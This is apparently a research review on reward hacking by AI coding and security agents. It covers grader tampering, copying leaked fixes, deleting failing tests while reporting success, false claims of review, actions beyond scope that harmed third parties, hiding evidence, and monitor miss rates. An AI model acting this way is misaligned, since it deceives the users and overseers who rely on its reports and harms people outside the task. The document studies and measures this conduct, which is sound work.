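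When METR gave o3 a set of programming-contest problems, the model replaced the grader's solution checker with one that always reported success. It then submitted the same trivial program for every problem and reported perfect accuracy.

METR found these cases in two ways. On RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research problems, it looked for implausibly high scores. It then read every run on the affected tasks and found many more attempts, including failed ones. On HCAST, its more varied set of software tasks, scores can't go above 1, so a hacked result can look just like a legitimate one. For HCAST, METR had another model flag suspicious runs for people to review.

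Agents have changed the set-up of games too. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told o3 to win at chess against Stockfish, a program it had no chance of beating. o3 never won a normal game, but it tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, in some cases by editing the file that stored the positions of the pieces.

### Finding the answer

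SWE-bench Pro uses real bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes are often public. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In June 2026, Cursor published an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor was a model given each task and trajectory but not whether the run had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where the agent retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

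The auditor found that in 57% of all runs, including failures, the agent had found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had found the fix in the project's history, which the test environment still contained.

Jain and colleagues at Cursor then removed the history and restricted internet access, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop was much smaller than the 63% might suggest because the agent could fix many of the bugs without help. If 63% of its original successes used a retrieved fix, it solved about 55% of all tasks that way and about 32% by its own work. Assuming that the 73% it solved under the stricter conditions included no tasks it had failed before, it could have fixed about three quarters of the bugs whose fixes it had retrieved.

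Both parts of that estimate are uncertain, because the 63% depends on one model's judgement and restricting the internet also removes documentation that an honest programmer might read. Still, the calculation separates how often an agent looks up an answer from how much doing so raises its score, and the two are easy to confuse.

Another developer, Poolside, noticed the same problem in its own model. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a version of Laguna M.1 whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped similarly, so the team suspected a reward hack and soon found that this test environment also contained the projects' history.

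BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts on the web. Shortcuts can be harder to define there, because an agent that looks for the answer key instead of the fact is still searching the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched for the answer key. Anthropic's analysis documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

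The effect on the score was small here too. Anthropic improved its checks and flagged 11 unintended solutions in runs where several agents worked together. When it blocked the leaked answers and ran those problems again, the agents still solved eight of the 11. The correction lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Agents have also tried to get material that was never public. Rogero reports that METR found Opus 4.6 trying elaborate ways to obtain the grading material on an early version of MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test described earlier. METR later found that GPT-5.6 Sol had exposed one task's hidden tests and extracted hidden code that described the expected answer to another task.

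### Doing an easier task and reporting the full one

An agent that can't finish a task may finish part of it and describe the result as complete, in ordinary use as well as in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, describes a session in which the user wanted an agent to update a set of automated tests. The agent could not get one test to work, so it deleted the test and reported "Integration Tests Converted".

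Just before writing its summary, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test but that most of the main functions were intact. It then gave the user a more flattering account. Zhang found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of sessions. In some sessions, agents falsely claimed that another agent had reviewed and approved their work.

An agent can also swap in an easier task in a way that is hard to see in the finished product. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that some agents on GSO made programs faster by removing features. A user who needs one of those features may not notice it is missing until much later.

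METR found a similar pattern when it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its 2026 Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking extreme steps to gain long-term power.

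### Meeting the goal at someone else's expense

Sometimes an agent does exactly what it was told to do, but in a way that harms someone else. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from the AI safety firm Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of files that teams use to build software. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

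A grader that measured only free space would have passed this run. Gray Swan caught it because it designs scenarios to reveal this kind of behaviour. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat across 25 such scenarios, which it describes as ordinary tasks.

Agents' shortcuts can affect people who have no connection with the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran security tests with internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In some of these, agents sent malicious files to real people. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

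Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face (a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks) and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

### Bad task design or fair problem-solving?

One objection is that many of these agents did what they were told. Ward makes this point about the chess experiment, in which the researchers told o3 to win and it pursued that goal by a method they had unintentionally left available. On this view, the fault lies with the instruction.

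The objection is somewhat convincing when the instruction seems to permit the shortcut. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be acceptable. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. Some may have taken the instruction literally, as a contractor might.

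Looking up a known fix can also be good practice. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 and couldn't, because its copy of the program already included the fix. The agent inferred that someone had fixed the bug and searched for the fix. An employer would probably want a programmer to do the same. Jain accepts that some tests should allow this kind of searching, and objects only when it changes what the score means.

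Flawed tests can also make honest agents look dishonest. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro. On 28.5% of them, the tests accepted a demonstrably wrong repair. Across 134 sets of results from leading models, scores were about 14 percentage points higher on these tasks than on sounder tasks that people had rated as equally difficult. Some of those passes are probably wrong repairs, but an agent can write a wrong repair in good faith and pass because the test is weak.

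Other tasks may be impossible to pass honestly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If all of those tasks rejected correct work, an honest agent could score only about 70%, and a score of 87% would be a warning sign. But broken tests can also be too lenient, so an honest agent might score above 70%.

A score that depends on copied fixes overstates what the agent can do, even if nobody told the agent not to copy. Copying the fixes is reward hacking either way, but it is cheating only if the agent had reason to know that copying wasn't allowed.

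Bad design and cheating can also occur together. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a security task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI was responsible for the mistake, but its systems still weren't a legitimate target. The model could have honestly reported that it was unable to finish.

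### What shows that an agent knew

Three kinds of evidence help show whether an agent had reason to know that a shortcut was unwanted: its stated reasoning, the instructions it broke, and any attempt to hide what it did.

An agent's stated reasoning is the most direct evidence of whether it knows it is cheating. Some agents in Zhang's sessions reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then disabled them without telling the user. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and go ahead anyway. But Rogero cites a benchmark on which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and these rationales often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

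An agent may have cheated even if its reasoning doesn't mention it. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. An agent that invents figures without comment, like the one that couldn't read the bills, may not leave any reasoning that explains why.

Researchers can also question the model afterwards. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". The models AISI tested described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said that the rules allowed it, possibly because they had misunderstood them. A "no" shows that the model can recognise the action as unwanted, but doesn't prove that this recognition played any part when the model acted.

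A shortcut is easier to verify as cheating when it breaks an explicit instruction. METR took a task on which o3 had planned a reward hack in 80% of runs and added "Please do not cheat" to the prompt. o3 still planned one in 80% of 20 runs. The instruction rules out the explanation that o3 thought cheating was welcome, although o3 might still disagree about what counts as cheating.

Even when a rule is clear, it can be hard to tell why a model broke it. Another METR task allowed only a few programming functions, and models often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether they had learned to break the rule for a better score or had lost track of it, so it left the task out of its examples.

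Concealment is the strongest evidence of the three, because an agent has little reason to hide something it treats as allowed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR graded each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). It found elements of both in 25 cases, and in five, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely.

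None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of its actions, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This result may partly reflect how METR found the cases. It chose 18 from its own tests because they were interesting and took most of the rest from what companies had published, which leaves out incidents that the companies missed or kept private.

By contrast, o3 was often quite open about its shortcuts. In the timed program, for example, it labelled the relevant line a "shortcut path" in a comment. This openness makes shortcuts easier to catch, though a false result is still unacceptable.

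Applying these tests to the main cases gives different answers:

| Case | Evidence about what the agent knew | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Figures for scanned bills | The agent made up the numbers itself | Fabrication |
| Company reports from the web | It had already tried to read the user's copies | Shortcut, and cheating if it hid the swap |
| o3's timed program | Its own comment called the method a shortcut | Cheating |
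| Known fixes on SWE-bench Pro | Weak, since looking up fixes is normal at work | Reward hacking |
| Deleted software test | Its reasoning mentioned the deletion just before it reported success | Overclaiming |
| Another team's file | Depends on whether it had seen that the file was in use | Cheating or honest error |

These labels describe a model's conduct, whether or not it has intentions like a person's. AISI likewise uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

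### When the developer supplies the answer

Sometimes the developer, not the agent, is responsible for a false score. Some leaderboard entries had scaffolds that passed answers to the model. In the attendance example, the scaffold's instructions at the start of every run would include the names of the late employees. The model would use the names like any other instruction, and might have no information showing that other entrants had to work them out.

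A reviewer who read only the agent's actions could then blame the model or see nothing wrong. To judge such an entry fairly, the reviewer also needs to see everything the scaffold sent. The score is equally misleading whether the model found the answer or the developer provided it, but only the first case is evidence of how the model behaves.

People who build a test can leak answers by accident. SWE-bench's builders did this by leaving later repairs in the project histories, though an agent that reads those repairs is still taking a shortcut. Jain notes that SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed them, and that Cursor was using copies from before the change.

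Developers are also responsible for what they report. When Cursor tested its own model, Composer 2.5, under the stricter conditions, the score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in its study. Cursor published the result and said it does not consider the original score reliable.

Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that calling agents "rogue" makes them sound human and obscures important issues. In one of his examples, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. Some edits came from an account whose name imitated a site administrator's, though the reason is unclear. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for months without disclosing it.

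## How often do agents cheat, and do newer models cheat less?

Measured cheating rates range from zero to more than 80%, mostly because researchers count different things on different tasks. In the latest comparison, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than most rival models. But rates have not fallen steadily across all developers, and models that rarely cheat on ordinary tasks tend to cheat more when doing the task honestly takes more work.

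### One model, six rates

Several groups measured how often GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, cheated, so its results show how much the choice of test matters. *EvilGenie*, by Gabor and colleagues, gave agents programming-contest problems, nearly all of which they could solve honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so any pass counted as a cheat. METR looked for reward hacks in its ordinary capability tests.

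| Test | What counted as cheating | Percentage of what | GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie, clear problems | Writing test answers into the program, or changing the tests | 145 problems | 0.7% |
| METR's RE-Bench and HCAST | Reward hacks | 789 runs | 2.3% |
| ImpossibleBench, contest problems with one wrong test | Any pass | 103 tasks | 2.9% |
| EvilGenie, ambiguous problems | Same as for clear problems | 9 problems | 44.4% |
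| ImpossibleBench, software repairs with contradictory tests | Any pass | 349 tasks | 54% |
| ImpossibleBench, software repairs with one wrong test | Any pass | 349 tasks | 76% |

How often an agent cheats overall depends on the mix of tasks it gets. If one task in 20 were impossible, an agent that cheats on 54% of impossible tasks and 0.7% of the others would cheat on about 3.4% of all its tasks.

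### When no honest solution can pass

Zhong and colleagues started with two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests. In some versions, one test had a wrong answer. For example, the instructions might call for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. In other versions, two tests contradicted each other. The researchers threw out altered repair tasks that the known correct fix could still pass.

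The instructions told agents to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Each agent could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. These are 2025 models, and the rates varied greatly with the wording of the instructions.

This design doesn't need a judge to decide what the agent was trying to do, but it has two weaknesses. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the "cheats" corrected a faulty test, which a user might well want, even though the agent broke an explicit instruction. An agent that tries to cheat and fails also counts as honest, so a more skilled agent can have a higher rate just because more of its attempts succeed.

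### When the agent could do the work honestly

In EvilGenie, each agent had ten minutes per problem and a folder containing most of the tests and the program that ran them, both of which it could read and edit. On the 145 clear problems, people confirmed one reward hack by Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) running GPT-5, three by Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and one by Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are too few cases to rank the three agents, since one case in 145 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 4%.

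The definition of reward hacking affected the measured rate more than the choice of agent did. On another 20.7% of the problems, Claude Code wrote what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution, such as a program that handles small inputs correctly but returns a fixed guess for large ones. They treat this as undesirable but not as reward hacking. If they had counted it, Claude Code's rate would have been 22.8% instead of 2.1%.

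*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used longer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. A set of rules checked the record of everything the agent did and flagged six kinds of exploit, whether or not the final answer was right. The exploit rate is the percentage of scored items that were flagged. An item is either one step or a whole chain of steps.

Thaman also made a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks. The shortcuts stayed the same, but an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The table shows six of the 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

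| Model | Tasks passed | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions. The increases for the two Claude models that had a rate of zero on the easier versions are small enough to be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13. The ranking of the models barely changed. A test on easy tasks may therefore show fairly well which models cheat more, but understate how much they will cheat on hard tasks.

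In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, agents cheated more on tasks that had been easy in their original form. The two results are compatible because difficulty has a different effect in each test. Making one of Thaman's tasks harder lengthens the honest solution but not the shortcut, so the shortcut becomes more attractive. ImpossibleBench tasks can't be passed honestly, and an agent that has trouble with the original repair will also have trouble making a contradictory test pass.

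### A gap between visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 programs from scratch, from a small data-reading tool to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests used several features together, as a real user would, without adding requirements. The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones, in percentage points. The gap doesn't measure the share of runs in which an agent cheated.

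Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap came almost entirely from failures on the hidden ones. The gap grew with program size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though, and some small programs also had large gaps.

The typical SpecBench failure was an honest error or a shortcut, as defined earlier, rather than cheating. On a database task, one agent passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because it had built each feature separately, and the features couldn't share information. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. In the clearest case, an agent stored the expected results of the visible tests and passed 97% of them, but none of the hidden tests. SpecBench is therefore better evidence that visible tests overstate quality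 than that agents cheat.

### Long tasks and security tests

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes these as the hardest tasks in the evaluation.

The 16% is the share of passes that involved cheating, so it doesn't measure how often agents tried to cheat. If an agent passed half of these tasks, cheated passes would be 8% of its runs, and any failed attempts to cheat would add to that. METR reported attempts to cheat for Claude Opus 4.6, which tried in about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test.

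Security tests give agents more opportunities to cheat, because the agent's job is to break into systems. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the agent has to find a hidden piece of text without going outside its assigned target. AISI counted a run as cheating if the agent went outside that target or did something the rules explicitly banned. AISI used an automated monitor to check the runs, and because the monitor misses some cases, it treats the rates as lower bounds.

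The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With that many runs, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the three OpenAI models are too close to rank and don't show a decline from one version to the next.

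*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that, across 22 models and 23 security tasks, 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the instructions didn't warn against it. Only 41.5% of runs passed, so cheated passes were about 15% of all runs. That is closer to AISI's figures than the much higher 37.1%. However, AISI also counted cheats that failed, so a comparison on equal terms would probably show a wider gap.

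An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found little cheating. It looked at how models from 2024 and 2025 had solved 40 security tasks and found four cases in which an agent had used a solution from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Kouremetis puts this at 0.3% of the records. That figure covers only solutions found online and is a share of all runs, including failed ones. Kouremetis's own rate also counts agents that read answers from the test's own infrastructure, and is a share of passing runs only. Because of these differences, the two rates don't show that cheating rose a hundredfold in a year.

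### How cheating changes a score

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. The agent scores 40% if the evaluator counts the cheated tasks as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% (four out of seven) if they are excluded.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counted it as cheating when the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallowed. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

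| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheats as failures, but it did not consider any of these numbers robust. Each way of handling cheats has its own bias. Counting them as failures can make the agent look too weak, since it might have managed the task honestly. The calculation from Cursor's audit suggests that Opus 4.8 could probably have fixed about three quarters of the bugs whose fixes it looked up. Counting cheats as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving them out discards data, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it left METR with none for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

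Kouremetis found a similar effect on ordinary pass rates. The average fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when only honest solutions counted, and cheating had inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Because cheating inflates some scores more than others, a ranking based on them could put the models in the wrong order.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show that a model's cheating rate on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to its rate on another. It had the highest rate of any public model so far in METR's tests, but in AISI's tests its rate fell between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

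### The newest comparison

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with reward-hacking results for 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
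|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, according to the report. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating scores.

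The precision of these scores depends on the number of runs, which must be more than 125. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be a single cheat. Every score would also be a multiple of 0.8%. Since 1.1% and 4.1% are not, some scenarios must have had more than one variant.

One cheat in 125 runs would be a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 4.4%. Four in 500 would be the same rate, with a narrower interval of 0.2% to 2.0%. The small number of runs also makes the lead over Anthropic's models uncertain. With 125 runs each, a gap as large as one cheat against five would occur by chance about 20% of the time. With 500 runs each, a gap as large as four against 20 would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

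These intervals assume that every run is independent, but an agent that cheats once in a scenario may well cheat again when the scenario is repeated. Each of the 25 scenarios can add up to four percentage points to the cheating rate, so Fable 5.2 could have a rate of about 4% if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated occasionally in many of them. The difference matters to users because cheating confined to one scenario might be easy to avoid.

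None of this changes the main result. Even with 125 runs, Grok 4.7's interval would be roughly 42% to 60% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 54% to 71%, both far above the leaders.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Thaman's results give this some support, since the models that cheated most on standard tasks also cheated most on hard ones. But harder tasks aren't necessarily more important, and a model might take more or less care when a mistake could hurt someone.

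### Ordinary use

Benchmark designers choose their tasks, often because they offer a way to cheat. Zhang's August 2026 study for Transluce instead looked at 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overclaiming in nearly 2% of them. Including milder exaggeration and other kinds of cheating would raise that figure.

With so many sessions, the sampling error is small, at about 0.3 percentage points either way. The result depends more on how the study defines "severe" and whose sessions it covers. At a rate of 2 per cent, a developer who starts ten sessions a day would encounter a severe case about once a week.

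Public complaints about agents are more often about overeagerness than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. It rated 3.4% as severe and 40.7% as doing no real damage.

These are percentages of complaints, and nobody knows how many trouble-free sessions there were, so they can't be turned into a cheating rate. They probably also understate reward hacking, because a user notices a deleted folder straight away but may never find out that an agent faked a passing test.

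### Do abler models cheat less?

Three of the studies seem to have different conclusions. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench. Jain argued from Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro that reward hacking is swamping gains in model intelligence. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the tests measure. ImpossibleBench counts only cheats that work, so greater skill raises a model's cheating rate. The gap in SpecBench mostly reflects unfinished software and shrinks as models become more skilled. We can't infer from either result whether a stronger model is more or less willing to cheat. Cursor's evidence is also mixed, because its own Composer 2.5 had the largest drop in score under stricter conditions and started well behind Opus 4.8.

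Thaman's results show more clearly that similarly capable models can cheat at very different rates. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 passed 88.5% and 87.9% of tasks, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. According to The Decoder, AISI concluded from its security tests that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating.

If training matters this much, it makes more sense to follow each developer's models over time. Anthropic's models have improved on fixed tests. Its newer models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on ImpossibleBench and in Thaman's tests. In an update that runs to Opus 4.7, Gabor and colleagues found a downward trend in cheating among Anthropic's reasoning models, but no significant trend across all developers.

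Yet Anthropic's 2026 models cheated a lot elsewhere. Opus 4.6 had an 80% cheating rate on MirrorCode, and Cursor found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro used a known fix, though looking up a fix is sometimes reasonable. Gabor and colleagues warn that a falling rate on a fixed benchmark may mean only that cheating has moved to harder tasks. As models improve, they can solve more of the old problems honestly and have less reason to cheat on them. The MirrorCode result fits this explanation, although its tasks are different in kind as well as harder.

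It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's newer models cheat less. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest on Gray Swan's tracker. That could be a large improvement, but the two models took different tests. Google's models can be compared on the same test. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon cheated in 18.6% and 8.0%. These models may also differ in size and purpose, so some of the drop may not be progress.

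A fairer test would adjust the difficulty to each model, for instance by using tasks that the model can solve honestly about half the time. Then a stronger model couldn't get a lower cheating rate just because it found the tasks easier.

### Better behaviour or better hiding?

A measured cheating rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of cheats the evaluator catches. If the measured rate halves, the agent may be cheating half as often, or an evaluator that used to catch every cheat may now be missing half of them.

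The share of cheating that evaluators catch varies widely. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to spot runs that were certain to be cheats. The models caught 86–89% of them on contest problems but only 42–65% on the more complex repairs. If evaluators catch 42–65% of cheats, a measured rate of 4% would mean a true rate of about 6–10%, ignoring false alarms.

False alarms can matter more when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues report that when METR used GPT-5 as a monitor, it wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of reward hacks. If an agent cheated in 10 of 1,000 runs, such a monitor would flag about eight of the cheats and about 46 honest runs. A low cheating rate measured this way is therefore unreliable unless someone reviews the flagged runs.

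METR found the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing it, OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these problems, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. It had some grounds for this concern, as in OpenAI's own incidents the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence, and METR saw the model reason about the test environment.

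A model that detects a test may also behave better than it would in real use. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model might still detect that it is being tested.

Results are hardest to fake when the cheating shows in the finished work. On ImpossibleBench, for example, passing a task shows that the agent cheated, whatever it writes in its reasoning. If GPT-6.2 Astra rarely passed a new set of impossible tasks but still solved the ordinary versions, that would be better evidence of honest behaviour than a low cheating rate reported by a monitor. Real coding sessions would also help, because the agent has less reason to suspect a test, but each result would need the same careful checking.

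## Why do agents cheat?

Agents cheat largely because reinforcement learning rewards any shortcut that gets past the grader, and because some situations make a forbidden shortcut look useful or acceptable. Good evidence supports both causes. It is less clear what training teaches the model, which could be a drive to please graders, a habit of finishing tasks by any means, or a mixture.

### How training can reward cheating

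Reinforcement learning strengthens an exploit that fools the grader just as it strengthens honest work. Developers therefore have to design training tasks carefully, as NIST points out, or the model may learn solutions that score well but nobody intended.

How quickly this happens depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a model tries an exploit in 5% of its training runs, and the exploit earns the reward 90% of the time. Suppose also that honest attempts succeed 2% of the time on a hard task and 80% of the time on an easy one.

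| In 1,000 runs | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded exploits | 45 | 45 |
| Rewarded honest attempts | 19 | 760 |
| Exploits as a share of rewarded runs | 70% | 6% |

On the hard task, only one run in 20 is an exploit, but exploits make up more than two thirds of the runs that training reinforces. On the easy task, honest successes outnumber exploits 17 to one.

The difference grows as training continues. If the model's next attempts have the same mix as its rewarded ones, each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest attempts by the ratio of their success rates. This factor is 45 on the hard task and 1.125 on the easy one. Exploits would make up 99% of attempts on the hard task after two rounds, but only 15% on the easy task after ten. Real training changes the mix in much smaller steps, but in the same direction. Exploits would become rarer only if honest work succeeded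 more than 90% of the time.

Some training methods add to the effect by scoring each attempt against other attempts at the same task, so a rare success counts for more. Under a common version of this rule, a lone success among 16 attempts gets almost four times the boost of a success on a task where half the attempts succeed. *Kevin* (2025) ran into this problem when training models to write fast programs for graphics chips. A small model often couldn't write a correct program, so the only rewarded attempts were probably those that copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. The researchers switched to a more capable model, but it still sometimes optimised the easy parts of a program and left the important part alone.

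### Training runs that ended in cheating

Alibaba's Qwen team saw cheating emerge in a coding agent. According to its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (February 2026), the agent trained by repairing real software whose fixes were already public. The team removed each project's later history from the training environment so that the agent couldn't read the fix there, but late in training the agent found new ways to fetch fixes from the internet.

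The team blocked commands that tried to reach an online code repository, and the agent got a message saying that the action was prohibited. Cutting off the internet entirely would also have prevented legitimate work, such as installing software and reading documentation. When trained without the block, the agent increasingly learned to retrieve known fixes as it became more capable. The team read through trajectories from training with the block and found that this behaviour had effectively disappeared. The agent also learned to work for longer, and its average run grew from 50 steps to 130.

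The comparison shows that an agent can learn exploits during training without anyone demonstrating them. But the comparison can't separate the effect of reward from the effect of growing skill, because the block removed both the opportunity to cheat and the reward for cheating.

*hacktrace* (2026) reports ten training runs with different random starting points and no countermeasure against cheating. Seven ended in cheating. In those seven, the model's programs passed the visible tests on 90% to 100% of problems but passed the full set of tests on less than 2%. Two other runs collapsed and passed nothing, and the last stayed honest but passed the visible tests on only 8% of problems. Some runs with a countermeasure passed the full set on as many as 38% of problems, so cheating seems to have kept the model from learning honest skills that it could have learned.

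The effect also appears in released models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of the eight settings had nothing to do with programming. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent could improve its ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers.

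All four models exploited these settings more after training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, exploitation rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This fits the training explanation, because developers had trained these models on mathematics and code. However, part of the increase reflects skill, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on complicated tasks to reach the point where they could cheat.

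### Does the model learn to please the grader?

A model that tries to please the grader and a model that tries to do what people want behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what people want. To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI created conflicts between what the grader rewards and what people want (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They used four snapshots of o3 taken at different points in its reinforcement learning. These snapshots had no safety training, so they were not the o3 that OpenAI released.

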